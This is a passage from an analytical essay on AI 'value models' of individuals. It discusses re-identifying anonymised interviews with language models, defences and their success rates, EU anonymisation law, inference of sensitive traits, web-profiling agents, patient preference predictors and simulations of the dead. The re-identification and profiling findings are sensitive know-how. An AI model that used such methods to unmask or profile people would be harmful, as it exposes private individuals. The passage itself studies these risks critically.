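Wen and Li also tested defences on 143 of their interviews. They chose only interviews that at least one of 12 setups had already identified, so the figures below show how well each defence protects people at risk.

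| Defence | Average success of the 12 setups |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original removal of names | 75.1% |
| Software masks remaining names, places and organisations | 62.0% |
| The same, then a model paraphrases the text | 45.9% |
| Paraphrase only the passages that seem to give the person away | 48.4% |
| Remove those passages | 35.1% |
| Replace facts about the person with false ones | 34.2% |
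| Tell the model not to identify anyone | 21.6% |

Researchers usually mask text before releasing it, but masking did little to anonymize these interviews. At least one setup still named the right person in 85.3% of them. The masking software looks for details like names and dates, and it changed less than half a percent of the text. It isn't designed to catch a phrase like "I dispatch ambulances and used to be the union rep", which contains no name.

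Removing the passages that attackers use worked much better. Wen and Li trained a small model to find these passages by showing it what earlier attackers had searched for, and it removed only 2.6% of the text. A university could do something similar by attacking its own transcripts before releasing them and cutting whatever identified people. However, the strongest attacks still succeeded more than half the time, and nobody has measured how much such cuts would reduce the accuracy of a value model. For example, the passage about Nuala's union years might both identify her and be the best predictor of her politics.

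False details halved the attackers' success and stopped every attacker in 44 of the 143 interviews. Some models detected that a detail didn't fit and treated it as a transcription error. False details would also distort a model of someone's values. If the university changed Nuala's job to bank clerk, her views on emergency services would no longer make sense. False details may also lead an attacker to an innocent person who fits them.

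The instruction not to identify anyone has the best average in the table, but it protects Nuala only from people who choose to use it. An attacker running his own model can leave it out. Compliance also varied widely: two setups stopped naming people correctly altogether, while three others still named them correctly almost as often as before, or slightly more often. Of the cases where models withheld the name, they had already found it in their search results in 37%, and they still described the person in some detail in 58%. An operator could reasonably give its own value model such an instruction to prevent accidents, but shouldn't count it as anonymisation.

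### Summaries and added noise

Replacing a transcript with a factual summary reduced accuracy only slightly in the Stanford study, but it does little for anonymity because attackers search for those facts. Lermen and colleagues began their attack by turning people's posts into such summaries. A summary of attitudes without biography would be safer. It could record that Nuala distrusts large employers and leave out the experiences behind that distrust. Researchers could easily test the accuracy of a model built from this kind of summary.

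The older mathematical methods of anonymizing data do not suit life stories. Lermen and colleagues point out that *k*-anonymity and differential privacy were designed for structured databases. Under *k*-anonymity, the curator makes the data less precise until each person shares their identifying details with at least *k* − 1 others. That is possible with age bands and regions, but not with a life story that nobody else shares.

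Differential privacy, which limits how much any one person can affect a published result, works well for averages. If 1,000 people answer a yes-or-no question, Nuala's answer can change the percentage who said yes by only 0.1 points, so a little random noise hides it. Protecting her individual record would take far more noise. If she randomly flipped some of her answers to 150 yes-or-no questions before handing them over, keeping the total privacy loss (ε) at 1 would mean each answer could be truthful only 50.2% of the time, which is hardly better than a coin toss. A model built from those answers would contain almost no information about her.

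A questionnaire without demographic details is a more promising compromise. Overall, it predicted people's answers as well as the interview did in the Stanford study, and it contains much less that anyone could look up. It would have to leave out age, region and religion, as well as rare facts such as an unusual illness. Columbia's public Twin-2K-500 files include many such details next to each person's answers, which makes the files riskier than the answers alone.

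Secure access, such as the query service once planned for the Stanford interviews, leaves the material identifiable but limits who can try to identify the participants. An attacker has no interview text to search from, and the service logs any attempt to ask the model about the person's job or home town. A dishonest employee could still copy the files. Wen and Li, who study these attacks, have chosen the same protection for their synthetic interviews. They have not published them and are designing a service that gives researchers controlled access.

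### The legal test

European law doesn't require anonymity to be perfect. Under the GDPR's preamble, a person is identifiable if somebody could pick her out by "means reasonably likely to be used", taking account of cost, time and technology. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), still a draft, explain how the EU's data protection authorities interpret this test. The public had until 30 October to comment, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

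For interviews and survey answers to count as anonymous, the chance of identifying someone from them must be "insignificant in reality", but it need not be zero. The EDPB counts searching the web and hiring somebody else to do the work as means of identification. Someone identifies Nuala if they distinguish her from other people in a way that lets them treat her differently.

Under the draft, data is anonymous if no record is unique, nobody can link a record to other information about the same person, and nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about that person from the record. Data that fails one of these criteria may still be anonymous, but the holder has to investigate further.

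Averages over a thousand people usually pass. Nuala's questionnaire fails the first criterion because her answers are almost certainly unique. It may pass the second, since the EDPB cites opinion-survey answers without demographic details as an example of data that is hard to link. Her transcript fails the first criterion and, if her union's website has a page about her, probably the second. The EDPB regards the material as plainly personal once an operator uses it to decide how to treat Nuala in particular.

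Holders of interviews could once argue that identifying someone from a transcript would take a skilled person days. That argument is weaker now that an attempt costs $4, because anyone who obtained the 1,052 Stanford interviews could try to identify all the participants for about $4,200. The EDPB tells holders to consider technology they can reasonably foresee, and recommends that they periodically recheck old data, because anonymous data can become personal later.

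The test concerns the chance that an attempt to identify someone will succeed, so a low price doesn't make every transcript identifiable. Most attempts on Anthropic's interviews seem to have failed. But the EDPB calls a dataset anonymous only if the protection works for everyone in it, and a holder that doesn't separate the identifiable records from the others must treat the whole collection as personal data. So if an Irish university published a collection like Anthropic's, and even some of the 43 matches were right, it could not call the collection anonymous, even if nobody could identify the other 1,200 people.

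Holders can have recipients promise by contract not to identify anyone, but the EDPB accepts such terms only as a supplement to technical measures, because the parties can change or ignore them. A legal ban carries more weight, since courts generally assume that people obey the law. The United Kingdom already makes it a crime, with some defences, to re-identify de-identified personal data without the consent of the controller responsible for it. Other countries could copy that rule, but the police would struggle to detect someone who runs an open model at home. The EDPB would also give the ban less weight if people were clearly ignoring it.

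### Anonymous for one holder, personal for another

The university has a list that connects participant numbers to names, so Nuala's file is personal data for the university. The market research company doesn't have the list. The central question in *EDPS v SRB*, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in September 2025, was whether data like this is also personal data for a recipient without such a list.

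The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank, Banco Popular. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, without having told the commenters that it would do so. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, found that the SRB should have told them.

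The Court held that a person's opinions necessarily relate to her, because they express her thinking. This makes it hard to argue that a file of Nuala's opinions is not about Nuala. But the Court also held that coded data isn't automatically personal for everyone who receives it. The same dataset can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another (Joshi, Brookes and Young, 2026, *The EDPB's draft anonymization guidelines*).

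The Court's third finding protects Nuala even if the company can't identify her. The duty to tell people about the recipients of their data arises when the controller collects it, so it depends on whether the controller can identify those people at that time. Since the university could identify Nuala, it had to tell her about the company.

The ruling is most useful to a company that receives only coded survey answers. If the company received the transcript, it would have to show that it couldn't reasonably find out whose it was, even though its staff could paste the text into a chatbot to try to identify the interviewee. The university also couldn't avoid the rules by hiring the company to run the model on the university's instructions, because the EDPB judges whether the data is anonymous from the university's position in that case.

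### The proposal to change the definition

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing this relative approach into the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. According to the text quoted by the National Law Review, information would not be personal for an organisation that cannot itself identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use, even if someone who might later receive the information could identify her.

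The proposal would change that second rule most. Under the EDPB's reading of the case law, if the market research company is reasonably likely to pass Nuala's answers to an insurer that could identify her, the answers become personal data for the company too. Under the Commission's wording, the company could treat the answers as anonymous, and only the insurer would have to comply with the GDPR when handling them.

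The EDPB and the EDPS objected that the new definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not", according to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*. By February 2026, the member states' governments had removed the definition from their draft in the Council of the EU. The D9+ business federations (2026), from eleven countries including Ireland, protested that removing it would undermine one of the package's main simplifications.

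The Council of the EU's explanatory note *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) describes what the governments were considering instead in April. A new article would move the test of "means reasonably likely to be used" from the preamble into the body of the GDPR. The EDPB would also be asked for a formal opinion on when coding data stops others from identifying someone. A critic complained in Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) that the compromise gives more power to the same regulators whose strict readings had made reform necessary.

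The governments kept the existing definition in the negotiating position they agreed on 21 October. White explains that talks between the EU institutions can start only once the European Parliament has settled its own position. Its members have proposed many changes, including more than 1,000 amendments on privacy that the privacy group noyb analysed for its *Ranking* (2026). On 17 November, Turki's *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (2026) still described the changes to the GDPR as planned.

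The Commission's definition would make less difference to interviews than either side suggests, even if the Parliament restored it, because it keeps the test of whether a company has means it is reasonably likely to use to identify someone. The definition could help a company that holds coded survey answers without the key, but a company with Nuala's life story would still have to explain why nobody on its staff could identify her with a few minutes of searching.

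## What a model can infer that the person never disclosed

The answers Nuala's model gives to new questions are inferred data, meaning statements about her that the software derived from other material. This is true whether or not anyone can identify Nuala from her interview. The university could give her a complete list of what it collected from her without telling her what the model would infer.

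### Retrieving an answer or deducing it

Park and colleagues found that their models derived survey answers from interviews in two ways. In direct retrieval, the participant has already given the answer while talking about something else. If an interviewer asks about someone's health and she says she is too ill to work, she has also answered a survey question about whether she has a job. In inference, the model combines what the participant said with general knowledge. A full-time student, for example, probably has no supervisor at work.

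The team used Claude Opus 5.5 to search 200 participants' transcripts for stated or implied answers to the 150 survey questions. On average, participants stated the answers to 10.5% of the questions, or about 16, and implied the answers to another 31%, or about 46, for a total of roughly four in ten. The same model made the predictions and judged which answers were implied, so a human reader might have judged some of them differently.

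In their interviews, participants stated or implied 70% of their answers about facts and behaviour, but only 24% of those about social and moral attitudes. They stated just 1% of the attitude answers outright. Almost everything a model reports about someone's moral views is therefore a deduction or a looser guess. Some of the deductions were broad. For example, one participant mentioned being "very liberal or progressive" in almost all situations, and Claude used this to predict their view on the death penalty.

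The interview model still did about five points better than the demographic one on questions whose answers the transcript neither stated nor clearly implied. Park and colleagues can't yet fully explain this. That complicates informed consent, because a researcher can't warn participants about a way of inferring answers that nobody has identified.

Personality is easier to infer than participants might expect. In the interviews, participants explicitly rated themselves on under 3% of the personality items, but they stated or implied an answer to 53%. The figure was highest, at 84%, for items on neuroticism, the tendency towards worry and low mood. A model will therefore usually have evidence about whether a participant is anxious, even if she never describes herself that way.

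These results show that deletion offers limited protection. If the university cut the sentence in which Nuala mentions multiple sclerosis, the model could no longer retrieve her diagnosis, but it might still infer it from her tiredness and hospital appointments. Replacing the interview with a questionnaire would make the data harder to trace to a name, but it would give the model at least as much to reason from. By the same test, participants' other survey answers stated or implied 55% of the answers the model had to predict, more than the interviews did.

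### Sensitive traits in ordinary text

Language models can infer personal details from text that people wrote without expecting anyone to study it. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models could infer eight personal attributes from the comments of 520 Reddit users. GPT-4's first guess was right for 85.5% of the attributes, at about a hundredth of the cost of human readers. In one of the paper's illustrations, a commuter complains about waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 infers that the writer lives in Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre. When software removed every place name it could find, along with other identifying details, GPT-4 still got the location right about 55% of the time, down from 86%.

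Human annotators supplied the correct answers, and the test kept only attributes they were fairly sure about. The result therefore shows that GPT-4 could nearly match a careful human reader. It is weaker evidence of what GPT-4 could infer about users whose comments gave a human reader no clues.

Later studies checked the guesses against what people had reported about themselves. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) used the long comment histories of 208 Reddit users who had put their age or sex in their profile labels, and filtered out comments that disclosed these directly. The system also traced each guess to the posts behind it, typically about 3% of a user's history. Given only those posts, a language model could infer the trait 52% of the time, compared with 7.5% for the same number of random posts. A user who knew which posts these were could lower her risk considerably by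 deleting them, though other posts might contain the same clues.

Political views are closest to what a value model predicts. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, had GPT-4o guess whether people were Republicans or Democrats from what they wrote about subjects other than politics. On a debating site, it could infer a user's party almost as reliably from arguments about religion as from arguments about politics. Science and health were also revealing, while sport, music and fashion were less so. The Reddit users in the study were popular members of partisan forums, so ordinary voters' party would probably be harder to infer.

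In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) studied the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which people described themselves, then had an open model guess each person's country, gender and age group from the remaining messages. The first 5% of a history contained most of the clues to country and gender.

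The last two studies report F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1. A model's score falls when it misses members of a group and when it wrongly includes other people.

| Study | Result by trait | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Staab and colleagues, GPT-4 | Sex 98%, place of birth 93%, relationship status 92%, location 86%, age 78%, occupation 72%, education 68%, income 63% | Human annotators' labels |
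| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4o | Sex 88.5%, age 81% | Users' own profile labels |
| Lee and colleagues, GPT-4o | Party, from non-political text: F1 of 0.69 on the debating site and 0.80 on Reddit | F1 of 0.50 for random guessing |
| Zaman and Garimella, Llama 3.3 | Country 0.86, gender 0.76, age group 0.51 (F1) | Lower scores from always naming the largest group |

A model can infer a person's health in the same way. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a model's first guess about mental health attributes was right 75% of the time, and one of its first three guesses was right 95% of the time. But the 240 test conversations were synthetic and about mental health, which made the test easier than inferring depression from a conversation about an unrelated subject.

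Language models are sometimes only slightly better at this than older software. GPT-4o's F1 score for guessing party from a single text was only about 0.04 higher than that of the best conventional classifier Lee and colleagues tried. The larger change is that anyone can type a question to a chatbot, whereas a conventional classifier needs thousands of labelled examples. The models in the table date from 2024 or earlier. Staab and colleagues found that larger models guessed better, so the models of late 2026 would probably score higher.

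### Profiles from public traces

An employer or a stranger may know someone's name and workplace without having any of her messages. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that starts from only the name and workplace. It searches the web, records what it learns and uses each new fact to choose the next search. The version running on Gemini 2.5 Pro found an average of 96 facts about each of 30 computer scientists who had agreed to take part, and 93% of the facts were correct. Human experts found 15, all correct. The agent and the experts both took around 20 minutes per person, and the agent cost less than $3.

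Computer scientists leave unusually long public records, so the team repeated the test with 30 volunteers from more varied backgrounds, who checked their own profiles and confirmed 92% of the facts. Most facts in the first test concerned careers, achievements and online accounts, not personal views on subjects such as abortion. But the agent also drew conclusions that appeared in no single source. It inferred one participant's weekly commute, the location of the family home and the participant's rough level of wealth from the times and places of their café and restaurant posts.

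*Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) does not release its Reddit data because the inferred attributes were considered too sensitive, although every post was already public. That was a sensible decision, and it shows why "she posted it herself" is a weak defence for a shadow twin. The person posted separate details, but somebody else combined them to infer things she never disclosed.

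### People who refused to take part

Suppose Nuala had turned the interview down. The university could still model her if it knew some facts about her and had interviewed other people about whom it knew the same kinds of facts. It would learn from those people which facts go with which answers, then use the pattern to predict her answers.

How well this works depends on what the university already knows. The Stanford results give a rough idea, although those participants did take part in the study. A model trained on other people's answers, and given only five demographic facts about a participant, predicted about four more answers correctly out of 150 than always guessing the most common answer would have. Knowing only someone's age, gender, race and politics therefore reveals little about her individual values.

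A person's undisclosed answers are much easier to predict if she has answered other surveys. Park and colleagues also trained a conventional statistical model on participants' demographic facts and their answers to other questions. Without an interview or a language model, it matched 72.6% of answers, about 20 more in every 150 than guessing the most common answer would. A panel member who has filled in questionnaires for years and then refuses to have a digital twin may therefore still be predictable from her earlier answers. Predictions might be less accurate for her than for a volunteer, though, because people who refuse may differ from those who agree, for instance in how much they trust institutions.

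Nuala can't prevent this inference by withholding consent, because the pattern comes from other people. Suppose 200 participants resemble her, herself included, and 160 of them support assisted dying, which gives an estimated 80% chance that she does. If she withdraws, the estimate from the remaining 199 is 79.9% if she was a supporter and 80.4% if she wasn't. Either way, the operator will predict that she supports it. The privacy scholars Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum called this problem the "tyranny of the minority" in 2014, because the few who disclose something can reveal it about everyone who resembles them.

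A doctor also estimates a patient's risk of a stroke from what happened to other patients, and nobody thinks the doctor should stop because the patient refused to join the original study. That is a good defence of learning the pattern, but it doesn't justify applying the pattern to a named person who has said no, for a purpose that doesn't benefit her. A rule to protect people who refuse should therefore cover applying the pattern. The operator would have to keep a list of people it must not model, so it would still hold a little data about people who wanted it to hold none.

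A model's prediction of whether someone would have agreed can't stand in for asking them, because even the best model in one test was wrong more often than right. *PrivacySim* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) tested nine language models on 1,000 participants from five earlier studies of data sharing. The models received each person's experience with AI, general attitudes to privacy and, where available, demographic details. The best model matched 40.4% of people's answers. Most questions had four or five options, so a random guess would have matched 20 to 25%. General privacy attitudes were often not the best predictor, because people who say they worry about privacy may still share their data.

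### Which inferences people accept

In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a language model could infer from their chat histories. Their software extracted facts from each person's messages, drew conclusions about topics such as identity, relationships and goals, and linked each conclusion to the messages behind it. Each participant chose six inferences that stood out, and the software added six that it rated as especially sensitive. One participant had only 11 to rate, so the study covered 215 inferences.

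Participants were more curious than upset. They rated 77% of the inferences as accurate, and their average comfort was 4.0 out of 5. But 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Average comfort fell to 1.7 for the 23 inferences that people found both intrusive and surprising. One woman accepted that she might be socially isolated, but hadn't expected the system to be able to infer it.

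Errors also caused discomfort. Participants rated 22 inferences as both inaccurate and uncomfortable, and 15 as accurate but uncomfortable. One participant had pasted in a job advertisement, and the software treated a detail from it as a fact about the participant. Another had asked about something once and found it recorded as a habit.

Participants' comfort depended even more on who received the inference. It averaged 3.75 when the AI company used an inference to improve later conversations, 2.58 when advertisers used it, and 2.34 when outside software used it to act on the person's behalf. Participants said they had chosen to deal with the AI company and got something in return. They were most willing to share inferences about their interests and least willing to share those about their relationships.

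The users wanted to correct or withdraw wrong inferences, prevent some accurate ones from being shared further, and let others expire when a task was finished. Several wanted to approve each transfer to a third party. Monteiro and colleagues recommend that services also show the messages behind an inference, because users relied on them to decide how to respond to it. A single off switch for all personalisation would meet few of these wishes.

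Eighteen frequent AI users who volunteered to see what ChatGPT had inferred about them are probably more relaxed about it than the public. Nuala is also in a worse position than they are, because she gets no better service in return for being modelled and the recipient is an advertiser she never chose. On this evidence, an operator can't cite people's comfort with ChatGPT's inferences as a sign that they would accept a licensed value model.

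### The legal status of an inference

In 2022, in case C-184/20, the EU's Court of Justice held that publishing data that can indirectly reveal a trait such as sexual orientation counts as processing special category data. A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published much of this online, including the name of a spouse or partner. A reader can often deduce someone's sexual orientation from a partner's name, even though the name is not special category data in itself.

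Under the ruling, an advertiser that knew only Nuala's views on non-religious subjects, such as hospitals and schools, would need her explicit consent or another exception before using them to predict her vote. This would apply even if she had never mentioned politics.

It is less clear how the ruling applies if the operator holds the same material but never asks about politics. The Court's reasoning depends on what the data can reveal, and the experiments above suggest that almost any long text can reveal something sensitive. Taken to its limit, the ruling would extend the strictest rules to surnames, shopping lists and film reviews, and to more kinds of data as language models improve. A workable approach could apply those rules once an operator asks a sensitive question or lets someone else ask one. The rules would then cover a general-purpose value model from the start, because its users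 can ask it anything.

A wrong inference can be protected too. In 2023, the Court said in a case about Meta that the ban on processing special category data applies whether or not the information revealed is correct. This makes sense because a hostile employer who believes a prediction that Nuala is gay may fire her even if it is wrong. Errors also affect some groups more than others. The model that Zaman and Garimella tested treated technical subjects as a sign that a user was a man and fluent English as a sign that a user was American. It misclassified half of the women as men and about half of the Pakistani users as foreigners, and placed no one aged 45 or over in the right age group.

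People can't always prove that an inference about them is wrong. Nuala can show that she voted for a different party, but a patient can't disprove a prediction that he will abandon his treatment next year. Partly for this reason, the legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed a "right to reasonable inferences" in 2019. It would cover high-risk inferences, those that invade privacy or damage reputations, are hard to verify and are used in important decisions. Before drawing one, an organisation would have to explain why the data is an acceptable basis for it, why the inference is relevant to the purpose, and whether the data and method are reliable. The person could then challenge an inference she thought unreasonable.

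This right would suit value models well, because it shifts the argument from whether a prediction is true to whether the operator should have made it. An insurer that wanted to set Nuala's premium from her predicted attitude to risk would have to defend the link between the two. It would also have to show that its method works, but interviews did not improve the Stanford models' predictions of how people behaved with real money. It is hard to say how reliable a method must be. A model that gets 73% of survey answers right may be good enough for testing a questionnaire but far too unreliable for deciding someone's treatment. EU law has no general right in this form, although the GDPR's principles of fairness and accuracy offer some of the same protection.

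California's privacy law covers inferences more explicitly. It counts as personal information any inferences a business draws to create a profile of someone's preferences, psychological trends, behaviour or attitudes, which nearly describes a value model. The law defines inferences to include assumptions, so a wrong one should count. In 2022 the state's attorney general advised that people who ask what a business holds about them are entitled to see the inferences it generated itself, even those based on public records or data it bought. The business doesn't have to reveal trade secrets, such as its algorithm.

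A Californian who refused to be interviewed could ask to see what a company had inferred about her from other sources, though her right to deletion might not cover those inferences.

### How the four views handle inferred data

Informed consent with controlled access works best against inferences drawn inside an archive. A committee can reject a request to ask the model about participants' mental health, even though the transcripts contain no question about it, and it can ask researchers to test what the model can infer before anyone else uses it. But the committee has no power over an agent that builds a profile from public web pages, and someone who refused to take part has no consent form to rely on.

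Ownership is the weakest of the four here. Jurcys and colleagues base a person's claim to the model on the data it comes from. If an operator predicts Nuala's views mainly from strangers' answers, then by their reasoning the strangers would have a better claim to the result than she does. Defenders of ownership could instead argue that a person should own whatever describes her, but that would also give a politician a property claim to every journalist's guess about her intentions.

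Legal rights over the data fit inferences better, because they depend on whom a statement is about, not who supplied the material. Nuala can object to a prediction based entirely on other people's answers, and under the proposal by Bonagiri and colleagues she could contest it without proving it false. As with shadow twins, she first has to find out that the prediction exists, and someone who refused to take part has even less reason to ask than someone who remembers being interviewed.

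Onwurah's ban could protect people who refuse, since it would require their explicit consent whatever the builder used to make a twin of them. Its scope would depend on whether predicting a few of Nuala's opinions counts as creating a twin of her. A company that uses its predictions to decide which advertisement or price to show Nuala is treating them as predictions about her, even if it argues that they only describe women like her.

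## Models of people who have died or can no longer decide

Nuala can dispute a prediction only while she is able to say what she thinks. Suppose a cardiac arrest at 70 leaves her unconscious and on a ventilator, and her doctors don't know whether she would want to stay on it. The university still has the model it built when she was 58. She can't correct the model's prediction or withdraw her consent, even if she would have hated the idea of anyone consulting it.

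### Predicting what an unconscious patient would choose

In many countries, whoever decides for a patient who lacks capacity is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard called substituted judgment. Irish law has similarly required, since 2023, that anyone acting for a person without capacity follow that person's past and present wishes as far as practicable. Often nobody knows what those wishes are. Most people never write an advance directive, which sets out the treatments they would accept or refuse, and those who do may not foresee the situation they end up in.

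Relatives who decide for a patient often have to guess what the patient would want. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes their guesses as only slightly better than chance. That is a little harsh, since a 2006 review by Shalowitz and colleagues put relatives' accuracy at 68%, but they are still wrong about a third of the time, and many find the responsibility distressing.

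The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed surveying the public about medical scenarios and using the results to predict a patient's choice from facts such as her age and gender. Critics objected that this treats her as a typical member of a group. Earp and colleagues, who include Rid and Wendler, responded by proposing the personalised patient preference predictor, or P4, a language model trained on material about the patient herself. This could include her emails, health records, questionnaire answers, choices in specially designed games, or what her relatives say about her. The P4 would estimate which treatment she would choose, how she would want others to make the decision, and how sure she would be. Its builders could give her medical records more influence than her shopping history by training the model on them more times.

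### How accurate the predictors are

All the tests so far involve people who could still speak for themselves. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used conventional machine learning and data on 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of ageing to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. The predictions were right up to 70.6% of the time. All three versions of the predictor, including one that used only demographic data, did better than the participants' partners. The study therefore provides stronger evidence against relying on a partner's guess than for collecting intimate data.

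In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng had GPT-4 predict people's choices between treatments from a sample of their other choices. It was right about 70% of the time. In one experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample choices to 64% with ten and then levelled off, so a short questionnaire may provide most of the information such a model can use.

*P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, from NUS Medicine in Singapore, gives a higher figure of 86.7% for agreement between participants and an early prototype. That figure may rest on only 75 answers, since the team cites a study in which 15 people worked through five rounds of scenarios, and 65 matches out of 75 would be 86.7%.

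*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026), a reply to critics, suggests that a medical version of the Stanford interview might reach 85% accuracy, much better than most relatives manage. But the Stanford figure is normalised accuracy on survey questions, many with more than two options, so it isn't fairly comparable with relatives' 68% accuracy on medical choices.

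Nobody can check a prediction against what an unconscious patient wants, so Earp and colleagues propose studying people who are close to losing capacity. Researchers would predict these people's choices from older data and compare the predictions with what they say shortly before losing capacity and, if they recover, afterwards. The researchers should also check whether the predictor predicts too often that people would accept treatment, as the twins in the vaccine experiment did.

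### Objections and replies

*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, 2026) argues that a personalised predictor fails whether or not the patient left any relevant evidence. If Nuala once messaged a friend that she would never want to live on a ventilator, her family should read that message, with its date and context. Training a model on the message strips the context away, so a joke may count for as much as a considered statement. If she left nothing relevant, the model relies on what people in general say, while its users assume the answer comes from her own data. Marchegiani would instead use AI to search for relevant statements and show them word for word, sorted into those for and against the treatment.

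Families should see the evidence, but some of it may be indirect, such as how Nuala described nursing her father or why she left the church. Search software could find fifty such passages, but her family would then have to combine them into a judgement, which relatives already do badly. They would also read private messages, perhaps including complaints about themselves. A hospital could instead show them a prediction, its estimated probability, and the few strongest passages for and against it.

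Other critics say that a language model can't understand the reasons behind a patient's wishes. Earp and colleagues answer that doctors don't demand this of relatives either. A son who reports that his mother refused resuscitation last month helps her doctors even if he doesn't know why she refused. This reply is fair when he is reporting something she said, but weaker when a model is guessing what she would want, because her reasons would help the doctors judge whether the guess applies to her current situation.

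A confident prediction may also put pressure on a family. If Nuala's sister-in-law thinks Nuala would want treatment to continue and the model predicts the opposite, the sister-in-law may feel she has to refute it. Earp and colleagues point out that doctors already ask relatives for their reasons, and that a disagreement with the model may reveal when a relative is acting on grief or money worries. They would let families ignore the model unless the patient had wanted it used, though they concede that a conflict with it could add to the family's stress. In a study they cite, only 21.8% of patients still gave priority to family involvement after learning that relatives often don't know what patients want.

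Several critics would rather spend the money on advance directives. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025) suggests a way to combine directives with AI models. In that study, 15 people trained an AI agent to make care decisions for them, and nine changed at least one stated preference along the way. One came to see resuscitation as a burden after working through a scenario. People seem to form some of these preferences by thinking about cases, so a model built from an interview on other subjects may predict a preference the person never had. Earp and colleagues welcome a suggestion that the predictor draft an advance directive while the patient is well. She could then correct its mistakes, and her doctors would have a document she had approved.

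People also disagree about what the predictor should predict. Earp and colleagues want it to find the treatment that fits a patient's deeper values, even if she would have chosen something else. Their example is a patient who refuses a drip only because she is terrified of needles. That seems right in her case, but it makes the predictor much harder to test. If a patient says she would refuse and the model predicts that she would accept, its developer can always claim that the prediction reflects her deeper values better than her own answer does.

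### Who consents for a patient who can't

Ideally, Nuala would have agreed to the predictor in advance and said which material it could use. For patients who hadn't agreed, Earp and colleagues listed four options in 2024 without choosing one. The hospital could ask relatives to consent, use only public material, go ahead without consent, or not use the predictor. By 2026 they wanted the patient or a proxy to consent explicitly to the use of each type of data, at least at first.

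In Ireland, relatives have no automatic power to consent for an adult, so the hospital would need someone with legal authority to act for Nuala. The GDPR still protects her data because she is alive.

A hospital has a better case than most operators for using a model of a patient without her own agreement. Someone has to decide whether she should be on a ventilator, and the hospital consults the model so that it can treat her as she would have wished. But that case covers only decisions about her care. It wouldn't justify keeping the model for research afterwards, or letting a relative ask it how she had planned to leave her money.

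### Simulations of the dead

After a death, no decision of this kind forces anyone to build a model. In *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars* (2024), the Cambridge researchers Tomasz Hollanek and Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska use three invented products to describe what could go wrong if companies sell such models anyway. They distinguish the data donor, whose data the simulation uses, from the people who inherit the data and the people who interact with the simulation.

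In the first scenario, a woman uploads her late grandmother's messages to an app. When her free trial of the premium version ends, the simulation starts advertising a food delivery service in her grandmother's voice. In the second, a dying mother leaves a simulation of herself for her eight-year-old son. It comforts him at first, but then starts to suggest that he will meet her again. In the third, a father secretly buys a 20-year subscription to a simulation of himself. After he dies, one of his adult children finds its messages exhausting but can't have it switched off, because the contract was in his name.

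The grandmother never agreed to be simulated, and the father's children never agreed to hear from the simulation he had consented to. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska therefore want consent from both the person simulated and the people who will use the simulation. They would restrict such services to adults, make it obvious that the user is talking to software, and give families a dignified way to retire a simulation, perhaps with a digital funeral. They think banning simulations of everyone who left no consent would be unworkable. As a partial substitute, an app could ask its customer whether the dead person had ever talked about how they wanted to be remembered.

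These scenarios are invented, and there is little evidence yet on how often such harms occur. In 2023, Anna Xygkou and colleagues published interviews with ten mourners who had used chatbots to cope with a loss, and many had found them helpful. We can't infer from ten adults who chose to use a chatbot how an eight-year-old would react, or what happens after several years.

If Nuala's relatives disagreed about a simulation of her, one simple rule would let each relative stop it from contacting them, but only her own instructions or an expiry date could delete it for everyone. An expiry date also makes sense because the simulation becomes less reliable over time. Bonagiri and colleagues classify a posthumous avatar trained on a fixed archive as a "static snapshot". In 2060, a model of Nuala would answer questions about events she never lived to see, using opinions she held in 2026.

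### What people say they would allow

The legal scholar Masaki Iwasaki tested attitudes to consent in *Digital Cloning of the Dead* (2024). American adults read about a woman in her twenties who had died in a car accident and whose family and friends could bring her back digitally. Some read that she had agreed to this before she died, and others that she had refused. When she had agreed, 58% found it acceptable, compared with 3% when she had refused. Of the participants, 59% opposed their own digital resurrection.

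Iwasaki concludes that the law should forbid such simulations unless the person had consented. His comparison strongly supports obeying a known refusal. It is weaker evidence about people who left no instructions, since no participant read about a woman whose wishes were unknown. For people who left no instructions, the 59% figure is more useful, because a default rule should usually match what most people would have chosen. But "resurrection" suggests a talking replica, and people may object less to a file of predicted survey answers.

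Few people seem eager to use these simulations either. In a 2023 British poll for the think tank Theos, 14% agreed that they would find comfort in interacting with a digital version of someone they had lost.

Tal Morse and Michael Birnhack surveyed Israeli internet users about the accounts and messages they would leave behind when they died. Some wanted their families to have access and others didn't, but many in both groups had done nothing to put their wishes into effect. So if someone dies without leaving instructions, we can infer very little from that about what they wanted.

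### Christopher Pelkey's statement

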